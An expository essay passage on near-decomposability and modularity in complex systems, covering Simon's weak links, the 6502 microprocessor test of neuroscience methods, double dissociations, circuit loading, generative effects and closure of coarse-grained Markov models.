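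Weak links can also add up. Suppose a building has 51 rooms of two cubicles each, and heat passes between every two cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 0.01. Each of these links is as weak as the wall in the first example, but every cubicle now has 100 of them, and together they add up to as much as its one strong link. Differences between rooms fade in about an hour instead of 100 hours, and differences within a room fade only three times as fast. The theorem still holds, because differences within rooms would again fade much faster than differences between rooms if the weak links were much weaker. But we can infer little about a system with very many parts from an upper limit on each single link, which is how Simon defined ε.

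Even then, the long-run proposition may still hold, because all the weak links in this building are equal and each room responds only to the average temperature of the others. The case is harder when the weak links are both numerous and irregular, because no single average summarises them.

Some methods for finding hierarchies would miss the combined effect of many weak links. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, notes that the matrices of real systems often lack the tidy blocks of Simon's example. Yang therefore sorts the links by order of magnitude. The strongest links define the smallest groups, and weaker links join these into larger ones. To measure how strongly a group affects an element outside it, Yang takes the strongest single link between them. A group of 100 elements that each have a link of 0.01 to the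 outside element would therefore count the same as a group with one such link. The user of the method also has to choose the cut-offs between orders of magnitude, based on knowledge of the subject and the accuracy needed. Yang presents the method as a practical aid rather than a means of scientific discovery, and its results should not count as independent evidence that a network is hierarchical.

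### Small signals with large effects

In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch defended the importance of hierarchy but doubted near-decomposability. He wrote that some connections in complex systems cut across the hierarchy, so the systems are not neatly nested like Russian dolls. Simon hoped these connections would matter less than the others. Cilliers thought this "a little optimistic", because the connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. He suggested that complex systems may be "decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time".

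In a nonlinear system, effects are not proportional to causes, so a weak link can have a large effect. Suppose room B contains a furnace that switches on permanently when the room's average temperature reaches 16 degrees. With the starting temperatures in the table and w at 0.01, the cubicles of room B even out at about 15 degrees, and heat from room A slowly warms them until the furnace starts after about 22 hours. If the wall let no heat through, room B would stay at 15 degrees and the furnace would never start. A model that leaves out the weak link is nearly right for most of a day, then badly wrong once the furnace starts. But someone who includes the link can still predict when the furnace will start from two numbers, one thermometer reading for each room, even though the system is nonlinear.

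Chaotic systems are a more serious problem, because small differences in them grow until they dominate the outcome. Suppose any disturbance to room B doubled every hour. After ten hours, a disturbance of 0.001 from room A would have grown to about 1. Making the link a thousand times weaker would delay this by only another ten hours. In the original building, by contrast, a wall that conducts heat a thousandth as well keeps the rooms' temperatures apart for about a thousand times as long. Subsystems that are chaotic inside can therefore be independent in the short run, but this period may be very brief even when the links between them are extremely weak.

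Whether the long-run proposition also fails depends on what passes between the subsystems. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but a piston responds only to their combined pressure, which is steady. If one subsystem instead responds to the details of another, an average of those details isn't enough to predict its behavior. *Simon on complexity*, another post on the same blog as *Complex systems*, suggests that mass protests may be like this. A broken phone chain or one leader's defection might decide whether a protest grows. The post offers this as a plausible guess about the uprisings of 2011 and doesn't test it with data.

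Simon's idea can still apply to nonlinear systems. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, found that results similar to those of Simon and Ando hold for the long-run behaviour of one class of nonlinear systems, which describe how prices change in an economy. Cilliers is right that the approximation is not guaranteed to work when links are nonlinear, but it may still work in a particular system. An investigator has to check whether that system's links amplify small differences.

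Simon returned to the subject in a chapter on views of complexity, which he added to the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. According to *Simon on complexity*, he wrote favourably about the mathematics of chaos but did not change his position on near-decomposability or discuss whether actual social processes are chaotic. He did begin a reply in the chapter, where he held that scientists can build "nearly independent theories for each successive level of complexity" and then add theories that connect each level with the one below. Scientists could thus understand a level in its own terms even when they cannot calculate its behaviour from the parts. This keeps a role for hierarchy in chaotic systems but weakens the third premise of the hope, which requires models of the parts to predict the whole.

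W. M. Elsasser had already raised a biological version of the same worry by the time of Simon's original paper. He argued in *The Physical Foundation of Biology* that, over time, the structural details of protein molecules influence a cell at all levels, so biologists cannot simply average them out. Simon called this a fallacy because he thought biologists could separate the details that control an organism's slow development from those that control its fast metabolism. That would follow if cells are nearly decomposable, but Elsasser's argument is a reason to doubt that they are.

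### Is the world hierarchical, or only the part that people understand?

Simon acknowledged that very few of all possible matrices are nearly decomposable. He still thought that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, and that systems in which almost everything affects almost everything else about equally are much rarer. His evidence came from systems that people had managed to describe, so it may leave out complex systems that escape notice, a possibility he raised himself.

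This doubt deserves to be taken seriously. People drawing a face usually start with the outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then fill in the details of each. Simon took this as a sign that people store what they know as an outline, which has no place for the relation between a detail of one part and a detail of another. Similarly, Egidi and Marengo argue that people who face a problem too large for them have to guess how to divide it, and that by treating the pieces as independent they almost inevitably ignore some real connections.

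To find out whether hierarchies are common or only easier to notice, investigators would need a sample of systems that nobody chose for being easy to understand. They could record the links between the elements before deciding what the parts were, then test whether the links inside the best groups are stronger than chance would produce. Input–output tables come close to such a sample, since statisticians compile them whether or not anyone understands the economy. But the statisticians decide what counts as an industry, so the data are already partly grouped. Computer simulations that record every link avoid this problem, but they show only what can happen, not what is common in nature.

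Prediction errors can also help show whether a system is nearly decomposable. When people misunderstand a system they have observed, their errors appear in the scientific record, whereas a system nobody has noticed leaves no trace there. If the observed system's hierarchy is only a convenient fiction, models that ignore the links between parts should err repeatedly in the same direction, and adding those links should reduce the errors. If the system is nearly decomposable, adding them should make little difference in the short run.

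The most direct test may be to compare systems by how they formed. If Simon's evolutionary explanation is right, near-decomposability should be more common among systems that formed from stable parts than among equally complex systems that did not. If hierarchies seem common only because people overlook other kinds of systems, the difference should disappear once investigators record both groups with equal care.

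## Can investigators find the modules? The microprocessor experiment

A system may divide neatly into parts that investigators still fail to find. Biologists can rarely tell whether they have found the right parts of a cell or a brain, because they have no known answer to check against. The parts of the 6502 microprocessor are already known, so Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to the chip and compared the results with what electrical engineering students learn about it.

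Their simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, stood in for an animal's behaviours. The simulation had no joystick and ran too slowly for anyone to play, so the chip only started each game and ran it for ten seconds of simulated time.

Studying the chip was in most respects easier than studying a brain. The chip has only one type of transistor and does exactly the same thing every time, and the investigators could change any transistor. If a method failed, they could not blame noise or missing data.

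### Clustering the wiring diagram

In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had already tried a method that groups transistors with similar patterns of connections. They applied it to the part of the chip that holds three registers. One group consisted of transistors that store a digit. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s. Another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a set of shared wires.

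The earlier paper presents this as a success, since computer architects would recognise the groups. The later paper calls the same result "superficially impressive" and nowhere near an understanding of the processor. Both judgements are fair, because the method sorts transistors into types but doesn't show which transistors together form a module. One register contains transistors of several types, and inverters occur all over the chip.

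### Disabling one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording next damaged each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. In 1,565 cases the damage had no effect, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

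Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use. For example, if Donkey Kong were the only one of the games to check the overflow flag while starting up, a fault in the overflow circuit would stop Donkey Kong but not the others. The circuit would still not be specific to Donkey Kong, because another game that checked the flag would fail too.

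The results also depend on the type of damage. Jonas and Kording forced transistors to stay on rather than removing them. In a NAND gate, where two switches sit in a row, a switch stuck on leaves a gate that still responds to its other input, while a switch stuck off fixes the output at 1. In a NOR gate, where the switches are side by side, a switch stuck on fixes the output at 0, while a switch stuck off leaves a gate that still responds to its other input. Some of the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors might therefore have stopped a game if they had been stuck off instead.

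### Recording the chip's activity

Neuroscientists often ask what makes a neuron fire. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on like a neuron's electrical pulse, and compared the rate of switching with the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness, but none of the five they present had any direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because the transistors' activity differed between stages of the game, which also differed in brightness. Researchers could also mistake tuning for evidence of function in artificial neural networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) cites studies in which strongly tuned units mattered much less than neuroscientists would expect, and in which strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

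Jonas and Kording then looked at which of 64 transistors switched on together. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on at once. A one-bit adder shows how signals can be strongly related as a group even when the pairs are not. With no incoming carry, its sum digit is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If each input is 1 half the time at random, neither input alone helps predict the sum digit, but the two together determine it.

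They also averaged the switching within regions of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Each region had its own rhythms, and faster fluctuations were weaker, in roughly the pattern seen in brains. Neuroscientists have taken this pattern as a sign that the brain keeps itself at a critical point between two kinds of behaviour, but that explanation is unlikely to apply to a processor. The chip's rhythms were by-products of computation and revealed little about how information moved.

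To trace influences between regions, Jonas and Kording used *Granger causality*. One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves a prediction of the other signal that already uses that signal's own past. The test is about prediction, so a barometer's needle can pass it as a cause of storms. The version they used allows for the other recorded regions but not for unrecorded influences. It gave these results:

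| Influence | Result of the analysis | On the actual chip |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction decoder on the flags | Found | Real |
| Instruction decoder on the registers | Found | Real |
| Registers on the accumulator, the register that holds results | Found | Real |
| One part of the decoder on the other | Found for Donkey Kong | Not real |
| Accumulator on the registers | Missed for Pitfall | Real |

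Three out of five is better than the other methods achieved, but the analysis had a large advantage because Jonas and Kording had placed their five recording regions on circuits whose functions they already knew. The method had to work out how the modules were connected, but it didn't have to find them.

The last method, *dimensionality reduction*, used all the transistors at once. It describes each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few signals shared by all of them. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

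These signals are real and important, but they don't identify any modules, since the clock drives the whole chip. The investigators could also compare the six curves with 25 known signals and choose the best matches among the 150 pairs. Someone who didn't know those signals couldn't have labelled the curves this way.

### Inferring a part's job from damage

Neuropsychology, which studies the mind through the effects of brain damage, has long had the same problem as the experiment with damaged transistors. If a patient fails one task and passes another, the failed task may just be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*. As *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains, one lesion impairs the first function and spares the second, while a different lesion does the reverse. For example, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's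 area impairs understanding speech. Difficulty alone can't explain both results, because neither task can be harder for everybody.

This is the core of the argument that double dissociations are evidence of separate subsystems. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice did much to develop the argument, and it has had some success. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes a patient, JB, whose short-term memory for speech sounds was selectively impaired, and argues that her case supports the existence of a separate store for such sounds. The paper acknowledges that the same logic may not work for other abilities, such as processing meaning.

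In the 6502 microprocessor, damage to one transistor stopped only one game, and damage to another stopped only a different game. This is a double dissociation between the games, but the chip has no module for either, so a double dissociation does not always show that separate modules exist.

Such inferences usually depend on the *locality assumption*, which holds that the undamaged parts go on working as they did before the damage. Farah (1994) criticised this assumption in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. If the parts interact closely, a patient's symptoms may reflect how the remaining parts behave without the lost one, rather than what the lost part used to do. Brains can also reorganise after an injury, which *Systemic neuropsychology* lists as another possible source of double dissociations.

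Plaut (1994) directed the criticism at modularity instead, in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*. He later supported this view in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) with an artificial neural network that linked written words to their meanings. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, some of the network's connections ran straight from spelling towards meaning, while others looped back and refined the result. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of the loops and depended less on the direct connections. Damage to the direct connections therefore mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to the loops mainly harmed concrete words. An investigator following the usual reasoning would infer one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, but the network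 had neither.

Random damage to either the direct connections or the loops could produce either deficit, so a pair of patients might not reveal that these are two separate parts. If the pair did reveal them, that would be a useful partial success, even if investigators mistakenly named the parts after the words.

Chance can produce the same pattern in a system with only one mechanism. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in such a network and explains them as the tails of a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 patients take two tests, and bad luck alone makes 5 per cent fail each test, independently of the other. About 48 will fail only the first test and about 48 only the second. A researcher who reports one striking patient from each group has found a double dissociation but no evidence of modules. Chater sensibly concludes that double dissociation isn't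 reliable as an abstract principle, so investigators have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

### Damaging several parts at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up on the chip experiment by asking whether combinations of lesions would be more informative. They evolved a network of 19 artificial neurons to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people.

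One of the network's output neurons represented doing nothing. Removing this neuron, with all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect on the score. But one of those connections was a loop through which the neuron inhibited itself, and cutting only that loop did more harm than any other single lesion. Without the loop, a signal from one of the inputs drove the neuron so hard that the network kept doing nothing. When Fakhar and Hilgetag also cut the connection from that input, the network played normally again. Neuroscientists have also seen a second lesion undo the harm of a first in cats and people.

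The locality assumption can mean that a lesion leaves the rules governing the other parts unchanged, or that it leaves their activity unchanged. Only the first was true of the network. Nothing in it could learn or adapt, so the remaining neurons followed exactly the same rules after each lesion, but their activity changed, and so did the behaviour of the whole network. An investigator who sees only the score can't separate the direct effect of a lesion from its effect on the activity of the other parts.

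Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore calculated each neuron's *Shapley value*, the average difference it makes to the score across many combinations of lesions. They found that the do-nothing neuron was the most important and traced its importance to the loop. The ranking from single lesions had missed this neuron, even though a second measure seemed to support that ranking. The lesions that lowered the score most also disturbed the correlations between neurons most, but two methods can agree and still miss the same thing.

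Combined lesions solve only part of the problem. A Shapley value measures how much a part contributes but not what it does, and Fakhar and Hilgetag found the mechanism only by examining the activity of the few neurons they had identified from these values. The number of combinations also grows very quickly with the number of parts, from 524,288 for 19 neurons to a number with more than a thousand digits for the 3,510 transistors of the 6502. Investigators can test a random sample, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, but a sample may miss a rare combination that matters.

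### Was the test fair?

Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that brains and chips are "not really comparable". He added that one group's failure with a chip doesn't mean that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools and theories, will fail with the brain. But he agreed with the main point that more data is not enough, and compared neuroscience with astronomy before Kepler and Newton.

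Jonas and Kording had anticipated the first part of this reply. Most of the differences they list, such as the chip's single type of transistor and its lack of randomness, should have made the chip easier to understand. But one difference counts against the test. A processor is general-purpose, and the programs that make Donkey Kong different from Pitfall are stored outside it, so looking for the parts of the chip that produce a particular game was bound to fail. A brain holds much of what it has learnt in its own connections, and Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. The comparison is weakest for the methods that match parts to behaviours, and stronger for the clustering of the wiring diagram, which didn't use the games.

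The games were also poor probes because each one uses most of the processor's functions in quick succession, so investigators can learn little from its failure about which function was lost. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. An investigator could, for example, run a program that only adds 80 and 40, then one that only adds 80 and 80, and look for the wires whose activity differs. Those wires would lead to the input digits, the sum, the carries and the overflow circuit. Jonas and Kording did not do this because neuroscientists can't make a brain perform one operation in isolation. That is a good reason if the aim is to judge neuroscience as people practise it, but the experiment therefore doesn't show the best that investigators could do with a chip.

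They did not try every method either, as Medical Xpress (2017) pointed out. Lindsay warns that investigators who already know how a chip works may let that knowledge guide them and then credit the method for their success. She proposes artificial neural networks as a better test, because nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task. Investigators would use a method to form a hypothesis, then check it by intervening in the network. This would show whether the method leads to correct predictions, but not whether it has missed modules that nobody knows about.

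### Methods that did better

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the 6502 with a method that learns from examples. They disturbed transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed almost immediately. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, this revealed only about 300 links among some 36,000 ordered pairs. They then trained a neural network on half of the transistors to recognise linked pairs from undisturbed activity, and tested it on the other half.

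They scored each method by its *average precision*, which measures how many of the pairs the method ranks highest are real links. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01.

| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The network was trained only on Donkey Kong, so its results on the other two games show that it learnt something about the chip and not just about one program. But it had to be given the correct links for half of the chip, and those came from experiments that nobody can yet do on most brains. It also recovered only links between pairs of transistors, not larger parts such as registers and adders.

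Even the true links varied from moment to moment. At one point in a game, disturbing one transistor affected many others, but at two earlier points it affected only a few or almost none. A switch can make no difference while another switch in the same row is off. Someone who maps a system's links over a short period may therefore capture its current state rather than its lasting structure.

Engineers who take apart unfamiliar chips do recover modules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of this work, describes how they start from a "sea of gates", sort the gates into groups such as registers and arithmetic circuits, and then identify what each group does, most often by its similarity to a familiar design. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes a tool that searches for the chains of carries in arithmetic circuits. The tool found the arithmetic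 unit of a simple 8-bit processor. Across the test circuits, it placed an average of 54 per cent of the elements in modules, but it could match only 29 per cent of those modules to a known operation. The average excludes an encryption circuit that had no carry chains.

This fits Jonas and Kording's remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Biologists have no comparable list of parts to search for. *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database* (2024) notes that chip designers reuse existing blocks, whereas little is known about the modules of a fly's brain. It groups similar neurons and arrives at 17 "potential modules".

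A good hypothesis about function can partly make up for the missing catalogue. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* responds directly to the chip experiment by analyzing a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. The paper hypothesizes that the circuit works as a ring, in which a peak of activity moves round as the fly turns. It simplifies the wiring to fit this hypothesis, then uses a computer to find connection strengths that make the ring work. The result shows that the wiring could track direction in this way, but not that the fly's connections have those strengths.

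### What follows for the hope

The 6502 shows that a system can have distinct parts without investigators being able to find them, even with a complete wiring diagram and unlimited recordings. Engineers with a catalogue of likely parts do find many of them in chips, so the 6502 doesn't show that the search fails for chips in general. Success depends on what investigators already know about the kinds of parts to expect and on how precisely they can test one function at a time. Such knowledge and precision are harder to get for a brain than for a chip.

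The experiment leaves the first premise open. The chip has modules and the methods missed them, so neuroscientists who fail to find clear modules in a brain can't conclude that it has none. They also can't treat clusters, rhythms or double dissociations as proof of modules, because Jonas and Kording tested the methods only on a modular system. Measuring the rate of false positives would mean running the methods on a system of similar size known to have no modules.

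## When models of the parts determine a model of the whole

The third premise of the hope is that investigators who have found the parts of a system, and have a good model of each, can join the models through their interfaces and predict the whole. People doubt this for two reasons, which they often confuse. The first is that the parts and their connections might not determine what the whole does. Few scientists believe that of a chip or a cell, and Simon's pragmatic holist need not believe it either. The second, more practical reason is that the models leave things out, and investigators usually make them by studying each part on its own. Even a circuit of four resistors justifies this worry. The laws of electricity determine every voltage in it, but combining simple, accurate models of its two halves gives a wrong voltage.

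### Properties that do not depend on organisation

Composition is easiest when it makes no difference how the parts fit together. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, calls a property aggregative if the whole is, in that respect, nothing more than the sum of its parts. The property has to meet four conditions:

1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps one for a similar part.
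2. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its kind.
3. It stays the same when someone divides the system up differently and puts it back together.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in contributing to it.

For everyday purposes, mass meets all four conditions. The mass of a bag of nails is the sum of the masses of the nails, no matter how we arrange or group them. Volume often fails the fourth condition, since half a litre of water mixed with half a litre of alcohol makes a few per cent less than a litre. Mass also fails it slightly inside atoms, since a helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately.

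An amplifier's gain, the factor by which it multiplies a signal, is a harder case, because the total gain of several amplifiers can depend on how they are arranged. Wimsatt allows the contributions of parts to an aggregative property to combine by multiplication as well as by addition, and two amplifiers in a row with gains of 2 and 10 have a total gain of 20 in either order, as long as neither reaches its output limit. But if the amplifier with a gain of 2 cannot put out more than 3 volts, the order can matter. If it comes first, a signal of 0.5 volts becomes 1 volt and then 10. If it comes second, the signal becomes 5 volts and then only 3. Regrouping the amplifiers can also change the total gain. If both receive the same signal and a circuit adds their outputs, the gain is 12. If they stay in a row and one-fortieth of the final output is added back to the input, the gain doubles to 40.

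Gain is therefore aggregative only for small signals, in one layout and without leaks. Wimsatt warns that approximations can make a system look more aggregative than it is, and that people wrongly assume that what holds for one way of dividing a system holds for others. He thinks truly aggregative properties are mostly conserved physical quantities such as mass.

Yet a person can calculate all of these gains by hand from the amplifiers and how they are connected. Wimsatt calls a property emergent when it depends on how the parts are organised, and he thinks the parts can still explain it. Composition needs only a rule for combining the parts, a much weaker requirement than aggregativity.

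Sometimes the results from models of the parts only need to be multiplied. Smilkov and Kocarev (2011), in *Analytically solvable processes on networks*, studied walkers who move around a network and also change an internal state at each step, by a rule that is the same at every node. In the long run, the share of walkers in a given state at a given node is the product of a number that depends only on the wiring and a number that depends only on the rule. If the wiring puts 30 per cent of the walkers at one node and the rule leaves 40 per cent of all walkers resting, then 12 per cent of all walkers will be resting at that node. This works because effects are proportional to their causes and every node follows the same rule. Smilkov and Kocarev can still solve the equations when the nodes follow different rules, but they claim the separation only for identical nodes.

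### Loading

A voltage divider has two resistors in series between a supply and ground, and its output is the voltage at the point between them. If each resistor is 1 kilohm and the supply is 10 volts, the output is 5 volts. An engineer who tries several supply voltages will conclude, correctly, that the divider halves its input. If the engineer then connects an identical divider to the output, with the supply at 10 volts, the second divider's output is 2.0 volts rather than the 2.5 volts expected from halving twice.

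The reason is that the second divider draws current from the first. On its own, the first divider carries 5 milliamps through each of its resistors. Connecting the second divider gives the current another path to ground, so the first divider's upper resistor carries 6 milliamps. The voltage across that resistor is then 6 volts, which leaves 4 volts at the first divider's output. Of the 6 milliamps, 4 flow through the lower resistor and 2 flow through the second divider, which halves the 4 volts to 2. This change in a part's behaviour when another part is connected to its output is called *loading*.

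| | Output of first divider (volts) | Output of second divider (volts) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the isolated models | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Direct connection | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Connection through a buffer | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Direct connection, second divider made of 100-kilohm resistors | 4.99 | 2.49 |

A buffer is an amplifier with a gain of 1 that draws almost no current from the part before it and supplies whatever current the next part draws. With a buffer between the dividers, the isolated models are right again. Using much larger resistors in the second divider has nearly the same effect, because the second divider then draws very little current from the first. This makes the link between the dividers weak in Simon's sense, at least from the second divider back to the first.

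Engineers can also improve the model instead of changing the circuit. The first divider affects anything connected to its output as a 5-volt supply in series with a 500-ohm resistor would. The second divider has a total resistance of 2,000 ohms, so it receives 2,000/2,500 of the 5 volts, which is 4 volts, and halves that to 2 volts. The improved model has only one more number than the original, and it gives the right answer for any resistor connected to the output.

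A model of a part made in isolation still holds in the whole only if connecting the part changes nothing that the model assumes is fixed. The halving model assumes that no current leaves through the output. Adding a buffer makes this nearly true, while the improved model drops the assumption and includes the current in the interface.

Models of the parts may not determine a model of the whole, even when the parts themselves stay the same. Schierwagen describes the usual ideal of taking a system apart as breaking the links between components without affecting the links inside them, so that each component's properties do not depend on its surroundings. The dividers meet this ideal, since every resistor has the same resistance inside and outside the circuit. But the simplified rule for the first pair does depend on the surroundings. In the terms used earlier, each resistor is a causal module,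 but the first divider, described as a device that halves its input, is not. Biologists who connect genetic parts run into the same problem and call it retroactivity.

### Effects that appear only on joining

Applied category theory, a branch of mathematics about how systems combine, has a general definition of surprises of this kind. Elie Adam called them *generative effects*, and Brendan Fong and David Spivak introduce them in their textbook on the subject with an example about which points in a diagram are connected.

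Suppose one map contains only a road from Ashby to Brook, and another contains only a road from Brook to Crane. An observer checks whether someone could drive from Ashby to Crane using only the roads on each map, and records "no" for both. But when the observer lays one map over the other, the combined roads connect Ashby to Crane.

Write A ∨ B for the system that results from joining A and B, and f(A) for what the observer records about A. There is a generative effect when

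f(A ∨ B) ≠ f(A) ∨ f(B).

For yes-or-no records, ∨ gives "yes" if either record is "yes". Here the left side is "yes" and the right side is "no", because both records on the right are "no".

The observer recorded too little about each map, just as "5 volts" was too little information about the first divider. If the observer had written down which towns each map connects, they could have worked out the answer for the joined map. The record doesn't have to include every road. Suppose two countries share three border towns. To find out which of these towns people can drive between using both countries' roads, an observer needs only three yes-or-no answers from each country, one for each pair of towns, even if each country has a million roads.

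Jules Hedges uses *compositionality* for the ideal of reasoning about a system by reasoning about its parts and how they fit together, and treats emergent effects as its opposite. By the definition above, whether a system has generative effects depends on what people choose to record about its parts. So when joining the parts produces a surprise, that may be a reason to look for a better interface rather than stop reasoning from the parts. But the better interface may be large. If the two countries shared a thousand border towns, the observer might need information from each country about nearly half a million pairs of towns.

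### When a coarse description is closed

The third premise involves both joining parts and *coarse-graining*, which means replacing many variables with a few at a higher level of the hierarchy. In Simon's building, for example, one thermometer reading represents the temperatures of all the cubicles in a room. A coarse description is *closed* if adding finer detail could not improve predictions of its future.

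A machine with three states illustrates the difference between a closed description and one that isn't. The machine works in state 1, has a broken motor in state 2, and has a blown fuse in state 3. Each day it moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state, which makes it a *Markov chain*. A manager who doesn't care about the kind of fault would like to merge states 2 and 3 into "broken".

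If a mechanic repairs either fault with a probability of 0.2 a day, the two faults can be merged into one state, "broken". A broken machine has a 0.2 chance of working tomorrow, and knowing which fault it has would not help the manager predict this. If the probabilities are 0.2 for the motor and 0.7 for the fuse, no single probability is right for "broken". Suppose the two faults are equally common and neither turns into the other. The manager's best estimate then depends on how long the machine has been out of order, because a machine that is still broken after several days probably has a broken motor.

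| Failed repair attempts so far | Chance of repair today if both probabilities are 0.2 | Chance of repair today if they are 0.2 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

A Markov chain is *lumpable* for a given grouping if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. The groups then form a smaller Markov chain. If the chain isn't lumpable, the next group usually depends on earlier groups as well as the current one, as in the last column of the table. Even the full history of groups may not predict the next one as well as the current detailed state does. For example, the manager can record every day the machine was broken and still predict less accurately than someone who looks at the fuse.

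### Three kinds of closure

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use closure to ask when a natural system has a level that resembles software. When a computer carries out the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on what individual electrons do. Rosas and colleagues define three ways in which a coarse level can be self-contained like this.

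A level has *informational closure* if its own past predicts its future as well as the system's complete detailed past would. The merged machine has it when both repair probabilities are 0.2, but not when they are 0.2 and 0.7.

To define *causal closure*, imagine two people trying to predict the manager's record of working and broken days. One sees only the record and the other sees every detail. Each groups together the histories they have seen that lead to the same expectations about the record. The level is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, which means that every difference that matters for the record's future is visible in the record itself. Rosas and colleagues proved that a level is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed, although the definition of causal closure looks more demanding.

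A coarse level is *computationally closed* if merging some states of the best model of the detailed behaviour gives the same model as building one from the coarse record alone. The best model here is the smallest one that predicts as well as possible. Informational closure guarantees computational closure when each coarse state depends only on the present detailed state, but computational closure does not guarantee informational closure.

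An artificial variant of the machine has computational closure without the other two. The repair probabilities are still 0.2 and 0.7, but a machine that is still broken the next morning is equally likely to have either fault, whichever it had before. If new faults are also split equally, the chance of repair given the manager's record is always 0.45, whatever happened on earlier days. The manager's two-state model is a proper simplification of the three-state model. But someone who looks inside and sees a blown fuse can raise the estimate to 0.7, and someone who deliberately blows the fuse of a working machine will find that 0.45 is wrong. The manager's model is fine for watching the machine but unreliable for predicting what happens when people interfere with it, which requires causal closure.

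In one of the paper's case studies, which bears directly on hierarchy, a walker moves at random around a network of communities. Links inside communities all have one strength, and links between communities all have another, weaker strength. Rosas and colleagues mention an example with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. If links have a strength of 1 inside communities and 0.01 between them, about 7 per cent of moves from any node in a small community lead out of it, compared with about 3 per cent from any node in a large one. Which node of a community the walker is on makes no difference, so the current community is enough to predict the next one, and the current community's size is enough to predict the next size. Rosas and colleagues conclude that both levels are causally closed, so the 80 nodes can be reduced to five communities, and then to two sizes, without any loss of accuracy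 at the level being predicted.

The closure is exact because all the nodes in a community are alike, and it would be exact even if the links between communities were strong. If just one node in each community had links to the outside, the walker's exact position would matter and the closure would no longer be exact. Weak links would then help in the way Simon described, because an average rate of leaving would be nearly right. Perfect symmetry is rare outside mathematics, and most coarse descriptions of natural systems probably work because of approximations like this.

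A closed level need not consist of modules. Rosas and colleagues also studied a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which artificial neurons switch on or off depending on the weighted activity of the others. The weights come from a formula that makes a set of stored patterns stable. They described the network by how closely its present activity resembles each stored pattern, and showed that these similarities are enough to predict the similarities at the next step. With five patterns, five numbers replace the states of all the neurons. But each number depends on every neuron, so an investigator could not find them by dividing the network into regions. People could understand such a network at the higher level, much as they understand the pressure of a gas, even though that level does not describe separate parts. The result depends on the formula for the weights and is no evidence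 that real brains have levels of this kind.

Closed descriptions can also be hard to find, because the number of possible groupings grows quickly. There are 52 ways to group five states and more than 50 trillion ways to group 20. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the necessary models may be very big. They add that causal closure lets us predict the effects of interventions only if the detailed description includes everything relevant. Otherwise it gives a best guess about causes, with the same weakness as Granger causality. Some closed descriptions are also worthless. For example, if we put every state of a system into one group, we can predict perfectly that the system will stay in that group, but we learn nothing about how it behaves.

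### Systems without shortcuts

A system may have a simple, closed higher-level description even if it is *computationally irreducible*, which means that there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to follow it step by step. Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural systems are irreducible in this sense. To learn the state of such a system after a million steps, someone has to work through all million steps or do an equally long calculation.

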